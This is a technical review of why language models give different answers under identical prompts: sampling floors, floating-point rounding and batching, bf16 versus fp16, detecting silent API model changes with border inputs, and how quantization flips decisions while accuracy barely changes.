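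Sampling produces a floor even when the probabilities are identical in both runs. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two independent draws disagree when one is "yes" and the other "no", which has probability

floor = 2p(1 − p)

Two runs disagree 50% of the time when the split is even, and still 9.5% of the time when p is 0.95. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in a clinical agent, a model that handles a patient's case in several steps. Audits of these agents change the patient's stated sex, race or insurance and count how often the recommended action changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. The action differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. All of the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and action, and the other 75 gave the same result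 all ten times. Across six models, the rate of disagreement between identical runs ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

A real effect adds surprisingly little to this floor. If a changed description moves the probability of an action from p₀ to p₁, the expected flip rate between one draw of each is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²

A shift of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate. Comparing the flip rate with the floor, the rate at which reruns of the same condition disagree, can mislead if the evaluator measures the floor only in the original condition. Suppose the probability of an action rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Reruns of the original condition disagree 48% of the time, but the original and changed conditions disagree only 46% of the time, so the flip rate is below the floor despite a clear effect. The direction of the flips reveals the effect,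 because 28% of the pairs go from "no" to "yes" and 18% go the other way, a difference of ten points. Paired significance tests use this imbalance.

The floor is an estimate. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured 13.6% on four cases, then 8.7% on the larger set. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a preprint on choosing a model for each query, found that 221 of 4,116 model-query pairs (5.37%) flipped between two runs. Two runs were too few to tell whether some models were generally unstable or the service had a temporary fault during one run.

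Comparing a model with its own earlier answers does not remove the floor either. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* uses each judge's decision on clean text as a baseline to factor out the judge's inconsistency, but this works only if the judge would make the same decision again. If a judge would change 5% of its decisions when rerun on the same clean text, those changes still count toward the flip rate for noisy text.

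### Border inputs as a detector

Near-ties make an evaluation unstable, but they also help detect whether a model has changed. Companies that offer models through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving text, can replace or compress a model without telling their customers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect such changes with border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

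Low temperature makes these prompts sensitive. For two options at temperature T, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one draw, for a small shift d in the margin, is

(d / T)² × p(1 − p)

At temperature 1, a shift of 0.01 logit on a tied prompt gives a ratio of 0.000025, so thousands of draws would reveal little. At temperature 0.01, the ratio is 0.25, and a handful of prompts can be enough. If one token leads by 0.2 logits at that temperature, p(1 − p) is about two in a billion and the shift is practically undetectable. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction of change if the top tokens tie, and approaches zero if one token leads.

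Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and small variations between runs. The variations between runs let a customer find border inputs from text alone, because a perfectly repeatable system would return the same token every time, even at a tie.

Their method, called B3IT, has two stages:

- To find border inputs, it sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that return more than one first token. An evenly tied prompt escapes notice a quarter of the time. It then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each token appears.
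- To check for a change, it sends five border inputs three times each, calculates the total variation between the new and recorded frequencies, and averages it over the prompts. A high average signals a change.

The check needs several prompts because sampling is noisy. Even if nothing has changed, three draws from an evenly tied prompt all give the same token a quarter of the time, which produces a total variation of about 0.5. This happens on all five prompts at once in only about one check in a thousand.

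Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by extra training, by removing weights or by adding noise. They measured the chance that it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also used only output text reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the model had been changed by a single step of extra training.

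They also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and found at least one on 78% of them. Border inputs for one model did little to predict those for another, so each endpoint requires its own search. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. At those endpoints' prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost an average of $0.52 a year.

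The trial found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed one, the replacement of Mistral 7B with a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two others may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model. Chauvin and colleagues cite no outside record for the remaining five. Without a full list of real changes, they could not count the trial's false alarms or missed changes.

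## Why can the same model and prompt give different answers?

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the same model and prompt should produce the same text every time. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 then split at later tokens.

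The weights, the prompt and the selection rule were the same in every run, so the logits must have differed. They differed because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling.

### Why the order of additions matters

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose it keeps three and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

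Language models represent numbers in binary formats that keep different numbers of digits. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps 24 significant binary digits. Among 16-bit formats, fp16 keeps 11 and bfloat16 (bf16) keeps only 8, which leaves bf16 more bits to cover a wider range of sizes. The next number above 1 that bf16 can store is about 1.0078.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the step from 1 to 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In fp32 both orders give the same total, though some other sums still differ in the last digit.

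A language model does many additions of this kind. Each number a layer outputs is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and the software determines how they are grouped.

### What changes the order

Servers process several requests together, in a batch, on chips called GPUs that have many cores. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums. With a small batch, many cores would sit idle, so the software may divide each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. Dividing 4,096 products into four groups of 1,024 changes the order in which the computer adds them. The software can also use different chip instructions for small batches, and these add the numbers in a different order.

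Attention sums over the earlier tokens in the text, which the software processes in blocks. In an example from Thinking Machines with blocks of 32 tokens, a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the software already holds 80 of those tokens in its cache and processes the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so it sums the same 128 tokens in five groups instead of four.

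Different hardware can change the answer for the same reason. Spreading a model over four GPUs instead of two divides some of its sums differently, and another type of GPU may have a different number of cores and different instructions.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU, which would make even identical runs differ. Thinking Machines dispute this. They repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, and they point out that a language model's usual computation has no step where the order depends on which core finishes first. Instead, the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Users can't see the other requests, so the server looks random to them even if its computation is perfectly repeatable.

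Other experiments support Thinking Machines on this point. In *Vega-Fafnir*, a preprint on a small Qwen3 model, Khan and Kumar R (2026) reran 60 prompts under identical conditions and got identical texts. Yuan and colleagues compared different batch sizes, GPU counts and GPU types, so their results don't depend on the disputed explanation.

A larger batch isn't necessarily more likely to change the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, run alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. The trial shows that batching can change the output, but one prompt is too few to show how often it does.

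### From rounding to an exact tie

Each layer passes its slightly altered numbers to the next, until the differences reach the logits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bf16 and fp16 runs of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. A typical logit differed by about 0.026 between the two formats. If the errors in two logits are independent, the gap between them shifts by about 0.037. That is enough to reverse only very close choices, but bf16 can also turn close choices into exact ties.

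With 8 significant bits, bf16 has 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Logits are therefore multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64. Suppose exact arithmetic would give two tokens logits of 20.05 and 19.95. The token with the higher logit should have 52.5% of their combined probability. In bf16, both logits round to 20, and the tie-breaking rule may pick the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

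In Felicio's data, a median of 1.16% of greedy steps were exact ties, or about six in a text of 500 tokens, and the share ranged from 0.15% to 6.21% across models and texts. The spacing between numbers is eight times finer in fp16 than in bf16, so a tie in bf16 is usually broken in fp16.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two setups continued the same text with different words. In one setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two tokens' logits were 0.125 apart in the first setup, which is one bf16 step, and practically tied in the second. That small shift was enough to change the word.

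### Single decisions: changed arithmetic and changed input

When a classifier answers in one pass, rounding can change the outcome only once. For the workshop paper *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers from scratch on tasks such as sentiment and news topics. They then changed how the software ran each classifier while keeping its weights and the texts fixed. They kept only the 158 classifiers that clearly beat guessing, since one that always gives the same label would look perfectly stable. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every logit exactly, so the noise floor was zero.

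In fp32, changing only the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved no probability by more than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, the same kind of change moved one prediction's probability by up to 56.7 percentage points. That prediction still kept its label, which is possible only with three or more classes. For example, a top class that falls from 97% to 40% still leads if two others split the remaining 60% equally.

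The labels that changed in bf16 mostly had small margins. Labels changed for 30.6% of predictions with a margin below 0.01 logits, compared with 0.18% of those with a margin of 0.25 or more. The number of classes also mattered. In a small test with 64 texts per task, the same change of batch shape flipped two labels on a two-class sentiment task and four or five on a five-class task, although the logits moved only about half as far on the five-class task. Kasa and colleagues attribute this to margins being narrower when more classes share the probability.

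Some of the classifiers choose a label by calculating the probability of the whole text under each label. They add up a score for every token, so rounding errors can accumulate with length. Kasa and colleagues cut 256 film reviews to between 32 and 256 tokens and changed the batch size in bf16. The largest logit change grew from 0.41 for the shortest versions to 1.53 for the longest, and the number of flipped labels rose from 2 to 7. In fp32, no labels flipped at any length.

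Padding had a much larger effect, for a different reason. Texts in a batch vary in length, so the software adds filler tokens to make them equally long. The model ignores the filler, but the filler can change the position numbers of the real tokens. If a ten-token text has its filler on the left and the software counts the filler when numbering positions from 0, the real tokens occupy positions 54 to 63 when the padded length is 64, and positions 118 to 127 when it is 128. GPT-2 adds a learned list of numbers to each token according to its position, so the two padded versions become different inputs, and their logits would differ even with exact arithmetic.

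Changing the padded length changed about 10% of all labels. All of these changes came from classifiers built on GPT-2, whose labels flipped in 35,591 of 176,778 comparisons (20.1%). Inputs to the classifiers built on BERT were padded on the right, so the text's positions stayed the same and no label changed in an equal number of comparisons.

Kasa and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-2 classifiers with positions that count only the real tokens. Changing the padded length then changed none of 25,986 labels. When they switched the same classifiers back to column numbers, 5,769 labels changed (22%). Left padding caused no changes in 29,463 comparisons with Qwen3, because its rotary position scheme depends only on the distances between tokens. The 10% figure therefore depends on the mix of models in the experiment and should not be applied to current language models.

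High confidence protects a decision much better against rounding than against a changed input. At margins of at least 4 logits, which with two classes means a probability of at least 98%, padding was less likely to change decisions than at smaller margins, but it still changed 51 of 46,006 (0.1%) between two classes and 312 of 74,745 (0.4%) among several. Changing the number format, or moving from a GPU to a compressed version of the model on a CPU, changed none in 3.65 million comparisons.

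In floating-point formats, replacing the other texts in a batch while keeping the batch shape fixed left every output identical to the last bit. In some 8-bit systems, the other texts can affect the output because the system calculates one rounding scale from the whole batch, so an unusually large value in one text makes the rounding coarser for all the others. With this kind of scaling and 256 texts per batch, replacing the other texts changed 14 of 384 labels from the GPT-2 classifiers.

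### How one token changes a long text

A written answer may contain hundreds of greedy choices. Khan and Kumar R ran Qwen3-0.6B in bf16 on 150 prompts and generated up to 128 tokens for each. They compared each output with one the model produced from the same prompt alone, one token at a time.

- Processing four prompts together changed 69% of the texts.
- Padding the prompt changed 68%. The software kept the positions of the real tokens fixed here, so unlike in the GPT-2 classifiers, only the arithmetic differed.
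- Speculative decoding changed 60%. In this method, a cheap procedure proposes several tokens and the model checks them in one pass, which in exact arithmetic would leave the text unchanged.

All 296 first differences between the texts occurred at steps with a margin of 0.375 or less, a range that contained 10.9% of positions.

Even rare flips can produce rates this high. If 60% of texts have changed after 128 tokens, the average chance of a first change is about 0.7% per token. If that chance were constant, 37% of texts would have changed by token 64, compared with the 32% Khan and Kumar R observed, and about 99.9% would have changed within 1,000 tokens.

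After the first different token, the two runs continue different texts, so their logits can differ by far more than any rounding error. Kasa and colleagues ran GPT-2 on three prompts with batch sizes of 1 and 32. In bf16, each pair of texts first differed within 14 tokens, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed overall. Each step has its own margin, so the initial margin did not indicate when the texts would first differ. The texts for the prompt with the smallest initial margin, 0.017, stayed identical longest, while those for the prompt with a margin of 2.2 differed after nine tokens. In fp32, all three pairs stayed identical.

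### Two formats, and what separates the steps that flip

Operators often serve the same model in bf16 on one machine and fp16 on another. Du and colleagues compared the two formats on models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical output.

The 100% figure comes from versions of Qwen2.5 that Du and colleagues describe as saturated in bf16. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the texts differed starting at the first token, so this looks like a larger numerical problem than rounding changing the outcome of near-ties. The range was 59% to 82% without these models and those at the low end.

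Du and colleagues checked whether the TinyLlama texts that changed had accumulated more error in the network. Of the texts for 100 school maths problems, 59 changed. After the model's 22 layers, the difference between the two formats' hidden states had an average size of 1.02 in the texts that changed and 1.14 in those that didn't. The margins averaged 0.039 where texts diverged and 5.7 at the steps chosen for comparison in the other texts. Small margins are expected at steps that flip, so the more informative result is that the error there was no larger than at the comparison steps.

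Of the 59 divergences, 30 occurred at exact ties in bf16, and the other 29 were near-ties. If the average margin over all 59 is 0.039 logits and 30 of the margins are zero, the other 29 average about 0.08, which is roughly one bf16 step for typical logits. Du and colleagues attribute these 29 to error that had built up earlier, because the margins exceeded their threshold of 0.001 logits, but that threshold is far smaller than one bf16 step.

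### Reasoning models

Rounding has many more chances to change the output when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues tested two such models and two ordinary chat models under 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. All runs used greedy decoding. The table shows how much the results varied on AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. Variation in accuracy is the standard deviation across the 12 setups, and variation in length is the standard deviation for each problem, averaged over the problems.

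| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Length, bf16 | Length, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

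Yuan and colleagues summarise the largest values as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst setups must be larger. On 30 problems, though, 9.2 points is fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point in bf16, while its response lengths still varied by 2,774 tokens. Changes to individual answers can cancel out in the accuracy score but still count towards the average variation in length.

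The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the chat models only 2,048, which explains part of the difference in length. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens often had nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models. The finer fp16 format usually reduced the variation, but not always, as with the Llama reasoning model. In fp32, the variation disappeared on AIME'24 and nearly disappeared on MATH500.

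### When a changed text means a changed answer

Most differences in wording don't change the answer. In the Feynman example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both give the correct birthplace. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B produced the same text in bf16 and fp16 for only 26.2% of programming tasks, but in 97.6% of cases either both programs passed the tests or both failed.

On maths problems the same model was much less stable. Of 100 problems, it solved 9 only in bf16 and 10 only in fp16, so 19 changed between right and wrong while accuracy went from 27% to 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of its problems, only 2% changed in this way. The two models received their prompts in different formats, so the comparison can't show that better models are more stable. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as expected by chance, and a changed digit can directly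 alter a calculation.

Whether a flip changes the answer depends on how the model tends to continue after each of the two tokens. Suppose two words are tied for most likely in the middle of the model's reasoning. If the model answers "yes" in 80% of sampled continuations after one word and 78% after the other, the choice hardly matters. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the choice of word largely determines the answer.

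In the 2024 paper *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues call such words forking tokens. To find these tokens, they generated many continuations from different points in a text and compared the distributions of final answers. They found many across seven tasks, and some were just punctuation marks. Because they sampled the continuations randomly, the experiment shows how much can depend on one token, but it doesn't measure how often rounding changes which token is chosen at these points.

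The margin of the final answer may not reveal that the reasoning forked earlier. If one word led to "yes" and the other to "no", the model can still give its last token a probability close to 1 in both cases. An evaluator who records the margin only at that token will see two opposite answers with wide margins, even though the choice between them was a near-tie hundreds of tokens earlier.

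## How many answers change when a model is compressed, and are they worse?

Quantization compresses a model by deliberately rounding its weights, unlike the rounding described so far, which is a side effect of how servers do arithmetic. The rounded weights take fewer bits to store, so the model needs less memory, and every later calculation uses them. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The software spaces the values far enough apart to cover the largest weight in a group, so one very large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group.

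Two models described as "4-bit" can differ widely in how many answers change, depending on how many weights share one spacing. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options in a single pass. Rounding to 4 bits changed 76% of Laya's decisions when each complete table of weights shared one spacing, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own.

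### Accuracy is a net figure

Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's, but this can miss many changed answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization methods to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven benchmarks. In their main comparison, accuracy differed from the 16-bit original's by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When they removed more and more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, its accuracy on MMLU barely changed at first, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

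The two figures measure different things:

change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

flips = (wrong to right) + (right to wrong) + (wrong to another wrong answer)

The change in accuracy reflects the number of answers that become right minus the number that become wrong, while the flip count adds the two together. Dutta and colleagues don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because exact matches between two models are rare when the answer is free text. Including these changes would raise their flip rates by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, and by 43% on MMLU, where a reported rate of 10% would become about 14%. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) proposes a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the overlap between the questions that the original and the compressed model get right.

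Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is also an average and can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the tokens in a test text looked like the original values with symmetric noise added, which leaves the average unchanged. If the noise affected every logit, however, perplexity would rise a little, because the softmax divisor would grow on average.

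### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

The balance between answers that become right and answers that become wrong is surprising at first. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to differences in margin. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a mean probability margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were closer to a tie, so a larger share of them changed. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

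Let A be the original accuracy, c the share of right answers that change, w the share of wrong answers that change, and q the share of those changed wrong answers that land on the right option. Accuracy stays the same when

A × c = (1 − A) × w × q

If the model had answered 60% of the questions correctly before compression, losing 5.0% of those answers would lower accuracy by 3.0 points. Of the 40% it had wrong, 13.2% would change, which is 5.3% of all questions. If a third of these changed to the right option, accuracy would regain 1.8 points. The net fall would be 1.2 points, within the 2% that Dutta and colleagues describe as negligible. Accuracy would stay the same if q, the share of changed wrong answers that become right, were 57%. Dutta and colleagues note that q is usually above one third because the remaining options are not equally likely.

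There is a good reason for q to be high near a tie. If the top two options each have a probability of 0.45, and these probabilities are accurate, each option is right in 45% of such cases. Swapping them turns 45% of the answers from right to wrong, 45% from wrong to right, and 10% from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy doesn't change however many of these ties flip. If the leader has 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30, swapping them loses twice as many right answers as it gains. Compression should therefore barely change accuracy if it flips only near-ties, but lower it if it also reverses wider margins.

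Compression can make far more answers wrong than it corrects. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, changed 36.4% of the 34-billion-parameter Yi model's right answers on MMLU and 55.2% of its wrong ones. If the model's original accuracy was above about 60%, it would have fallen even if every changed wrong answer had become right. None of the 4-bit methods damaged this model as much.

### Compression measured against the noise floor

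Dutta and colleagues did not separate the flips caused by compression from those that a restart or a different program would have caused anyway. In the preprint *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured both kinds of flip on the same questions. They used two of Cloudflare's models, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. These "decision models" choose an answer from a fixed list, such as the 77 intentions a bank customer's message might express. They tested the models on the first 200 questions from each of twelve public tasks, 2,400 in all.

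| What changed | Clef-flash: decisions flipped | Clef: decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the serving program llama.cpp | 0% | 0% |
| Restart of the serving program vLLM, depending on the number format | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Different serving program, same 16-bit format | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different software routine for some layers | 0.42% | 0.58% |
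| 8-bit compression | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| 4-bit compression | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

On both models, both 4-bit formats flipped more decisions than any other source of flips. The milder 8-bit format is harder to distinguish from a restart. It flipped 21 of Clef-flash's decisions, and restarting the same model in a 4-bit format flipped 20. Blagojevich and Sunderland had wrongly predicted in writing that the other 8-bit format would flip no more decisions than a restart, and that changing the serving program would flip at least as many as 8-bit compression.

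Restarting the model mostly changed which near-ties flipped and hardly changed how many. Three separately started copies of Clef in NVFP4, one of the 4-bit formats, disagreed with each other on 4 to 22 decisions. Compared with the 16-bit reference, they flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland say an operator accepts some changed decisions in exchange for using less memory, but they consider disagreement between identical copies of a server a defect. All their results come from one type of machine and two related models, so identical copies may disagree more or less often on other systems.

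They also ran the full set of 31,275 questions and sorted each flip by its effect on correctness.

| Model and format | Flips | Got worse | Got better | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| Clef-flash, 8-bit (FP8) | 374 | 193 | 129 | 52 | −64 |
| Clef-flash, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
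| Clef-flash, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| Clef, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| Clef, 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| Clef, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| Clef, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

In the Q4_K_M format, 436 of Clef's decisions got worse, but its net loss was only six right answers, or 0.02 percentage points. Its flips went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and about an eighth went from one wrong answer to another, which is close to what the example of two tied options would suggest. NVFP4 caused the most flips on both models and had the highest ratio of worse answers to better ones. The pattern is only rough, because Clef's ratio was lower for Q4_K_M than for either 8-bit format.

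A large number of cancelling flips also makes a real loss harder to detect. Of Clef's 1,000 flips in Q4_K_M, 866 affected correctness. If each of them had gone up or down like a coin toss, the net change would have had a standard deviation of √866, or 29 questions. Any net change within about 58 questions, or 0.18 points, would be unremarkable. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, turn this into a planning rule. With m questions and a share ρ on which the two versions disagree, the smallest accuracy change that a test can reliably detect is at most

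(z₁ + z₂) × √(ρ / m)

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the evaluator accepts. For the usual choice of 5% false alarms and 20% missed effects, they add up to 2.8. If the versions disagree on 5% of 1,000 questions, the result is 2.0 points. A report of "no significant loss" from such a test is compatible with a real loss of more than a point.

### Which answers change

The flips were concentrated in questions where the original model was unsure. For Clef-flash, 16.3% of the questions had a top probability below 0.7. These questions accounted for 86% of the flips under NVFP4, 90% under Q4_K_M and all of them under Q8_0. Among questions where the original model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, NVFP4 still flipped 11 of 18,125 for Clef-flash and 28 of 19,233 for Clef.

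A flip rate therefore depends on the questions as well as on the compression. Using one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found 8% to 16% flips on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physics. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports a larger contrast. On invented items resembling its training data, Laya had a median margin of 5.7, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions. On questions from public benchmarks, the median margin was 0.7 and the same rounding changed 21.4%. Laya answered only 37% of those benchmark questions correctly, so many of the answers that changed were already wrong. Of the 171 changed decisions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right, and 71 from one wrong answer to another. An operator who measures flips on familiar items will underestimate the rate on unfamiliar ones.

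### Reward models and judges

Preference decisions have only two options, so every wrong decision that flips becomes right. Shewale and colleagues compressed eight reward models with four 4-bit methods and tested them on 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the preferences changed.

The cancellation was most extreme in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Compression changed 119 of its preferences (3.99%), 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%. The model had originally been right on about 2,639 pairs and wrong on 346, so compression reversed 2.3% of its right decisions and 17% of its wrong ones.

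Accuracy can fall even when wrong decisions flip at a higher rate than right ones. After compression by plain rounding to the nearest 4-bit value, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed about 10% of its right decisions and 30% of its wrong ones. It had started with seven times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so 258 pairs went from right to wrong and 110 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

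Shewale and colleagues measured each margin in noise units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the change that compression made to the margins. In every combination of reward model and compression method, at least 88.9% of the flips came from decisions within two units of the boundary. Larger models had a smaller share of decisions in that range. Under one method, the share fell from 24.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and the flip rate on RewardBench fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

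The same account failed for one of three judges, which are chat models that answer "A" or "B" when asked which response is better. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge changed 37.6% of its verdicts after plain rounding, while the Gaussian formula predicted 23.6%. Many of the verdicts that flipped had been three to five noise units from the decision boundary, where the formula gives a flip probability of at most about 0.1%, so noise of the measured size does not explain them. In a larger judge from the same series, compression changed only 6.37% of verdicts, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better.

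A standard 8-bit conversion for ordinary processors changed 30% of Laya's decisions. Nearly all the damage came through one type of layer, and keeping that layer in 32-bit numbers reduced the figure to 2.9%. When far more answers flip than near-ties can explain, the cause may be a similar fault that an engineer can fix.

### Do margins shrink, or do they shift?

Researchers disagree about what compression does to a margin on average. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that it shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. As *Sirius-Tiamat* gives the formula, a margin m becomes

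m′ ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below one. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, this fit predicts the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

*Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to Laya's margins and found almost no shrinkage from rounding the weights. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, even at 3 bits. The offset b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −0.43 at 4 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits, while the standard deviation around the line grew from 0.14 to 2.47. This fit also predicted the flip rate on held-out items well, to within 1.3 points, despite having the opposite interpretation, so good predictions of the flip rate cannot settle the dispute.

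Deleting layers shrank Laya's margins. After the removal of its top eight layers, the line fitted to the new margins against the old ones had a slope of 0.11 and an offset of −0.18. A margin of 5 became about 0.37, which lowers a probability of 99% to 59% when there are two options. But only 2.4% of the decisions changed, because shrinking by itself leaves the same option ahead. The fitted line had predicted 11.6%.

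Shewale and colleagues found both behaviours among reward models. Plain rounding reduced the margins of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by about two fifths, with almost no constant shift. But adding shrinkage and an offset to the noise formula did little to improve its predictions of held-out flips. The predictions got better in only 17 of 30 settings, and got worse in five of the eight that used plain rounding.

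Some evidence fits either account. *HiFA4* (2026), a preprint on 4-bit attention, plotted the logit gap between the top two options before and after compression. The gaps moved towards zero even on questions that all versions of the model answered correctly. A proportional shrinkage or a constant fall would have that effect, and noise alone could produce some of it.

Near-ties are a better test of whether compression shrinks m proportionally or lowers it by a constant amount. When m is close to zero, c × m is too, so under proportional shrinkage noise determines the outcome and half of the near-ties should flip. A constant fall equal to Laya's offset of −0.43 at 4 bits, with a scatter of 1.30, should flip about 63%. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, about half flipped, which counts against a constant fall in the two language models tested there. Laya's offset could still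 be right, because Laya is a different kind of model and chooses among up to twelve named options.

Calling the disturbance "noise" is also a simplification, because it is partly predictable. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared the errors of different 3-bit and 4-bit methods on web text. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so texts with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under another. The size of the original model's internal states helped predict which texts would have large errors. The study measured errors in text prediction rather than flips, but its results make it doubtful that compression adds the same amount of noise to every question, as the simplest Gaussian formula assumes.

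Compression can also shift scores in a common direction. In the preprint *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed a model that answers questions about images. Compression flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%) and barely changed accuracy. However, the model's yes/no scores could move towards those it produces when an averaged image replaces the real one. Such a shift suggests that the compressed model relies less on the picture, which neither accuracy nor the flip rate would reveal.

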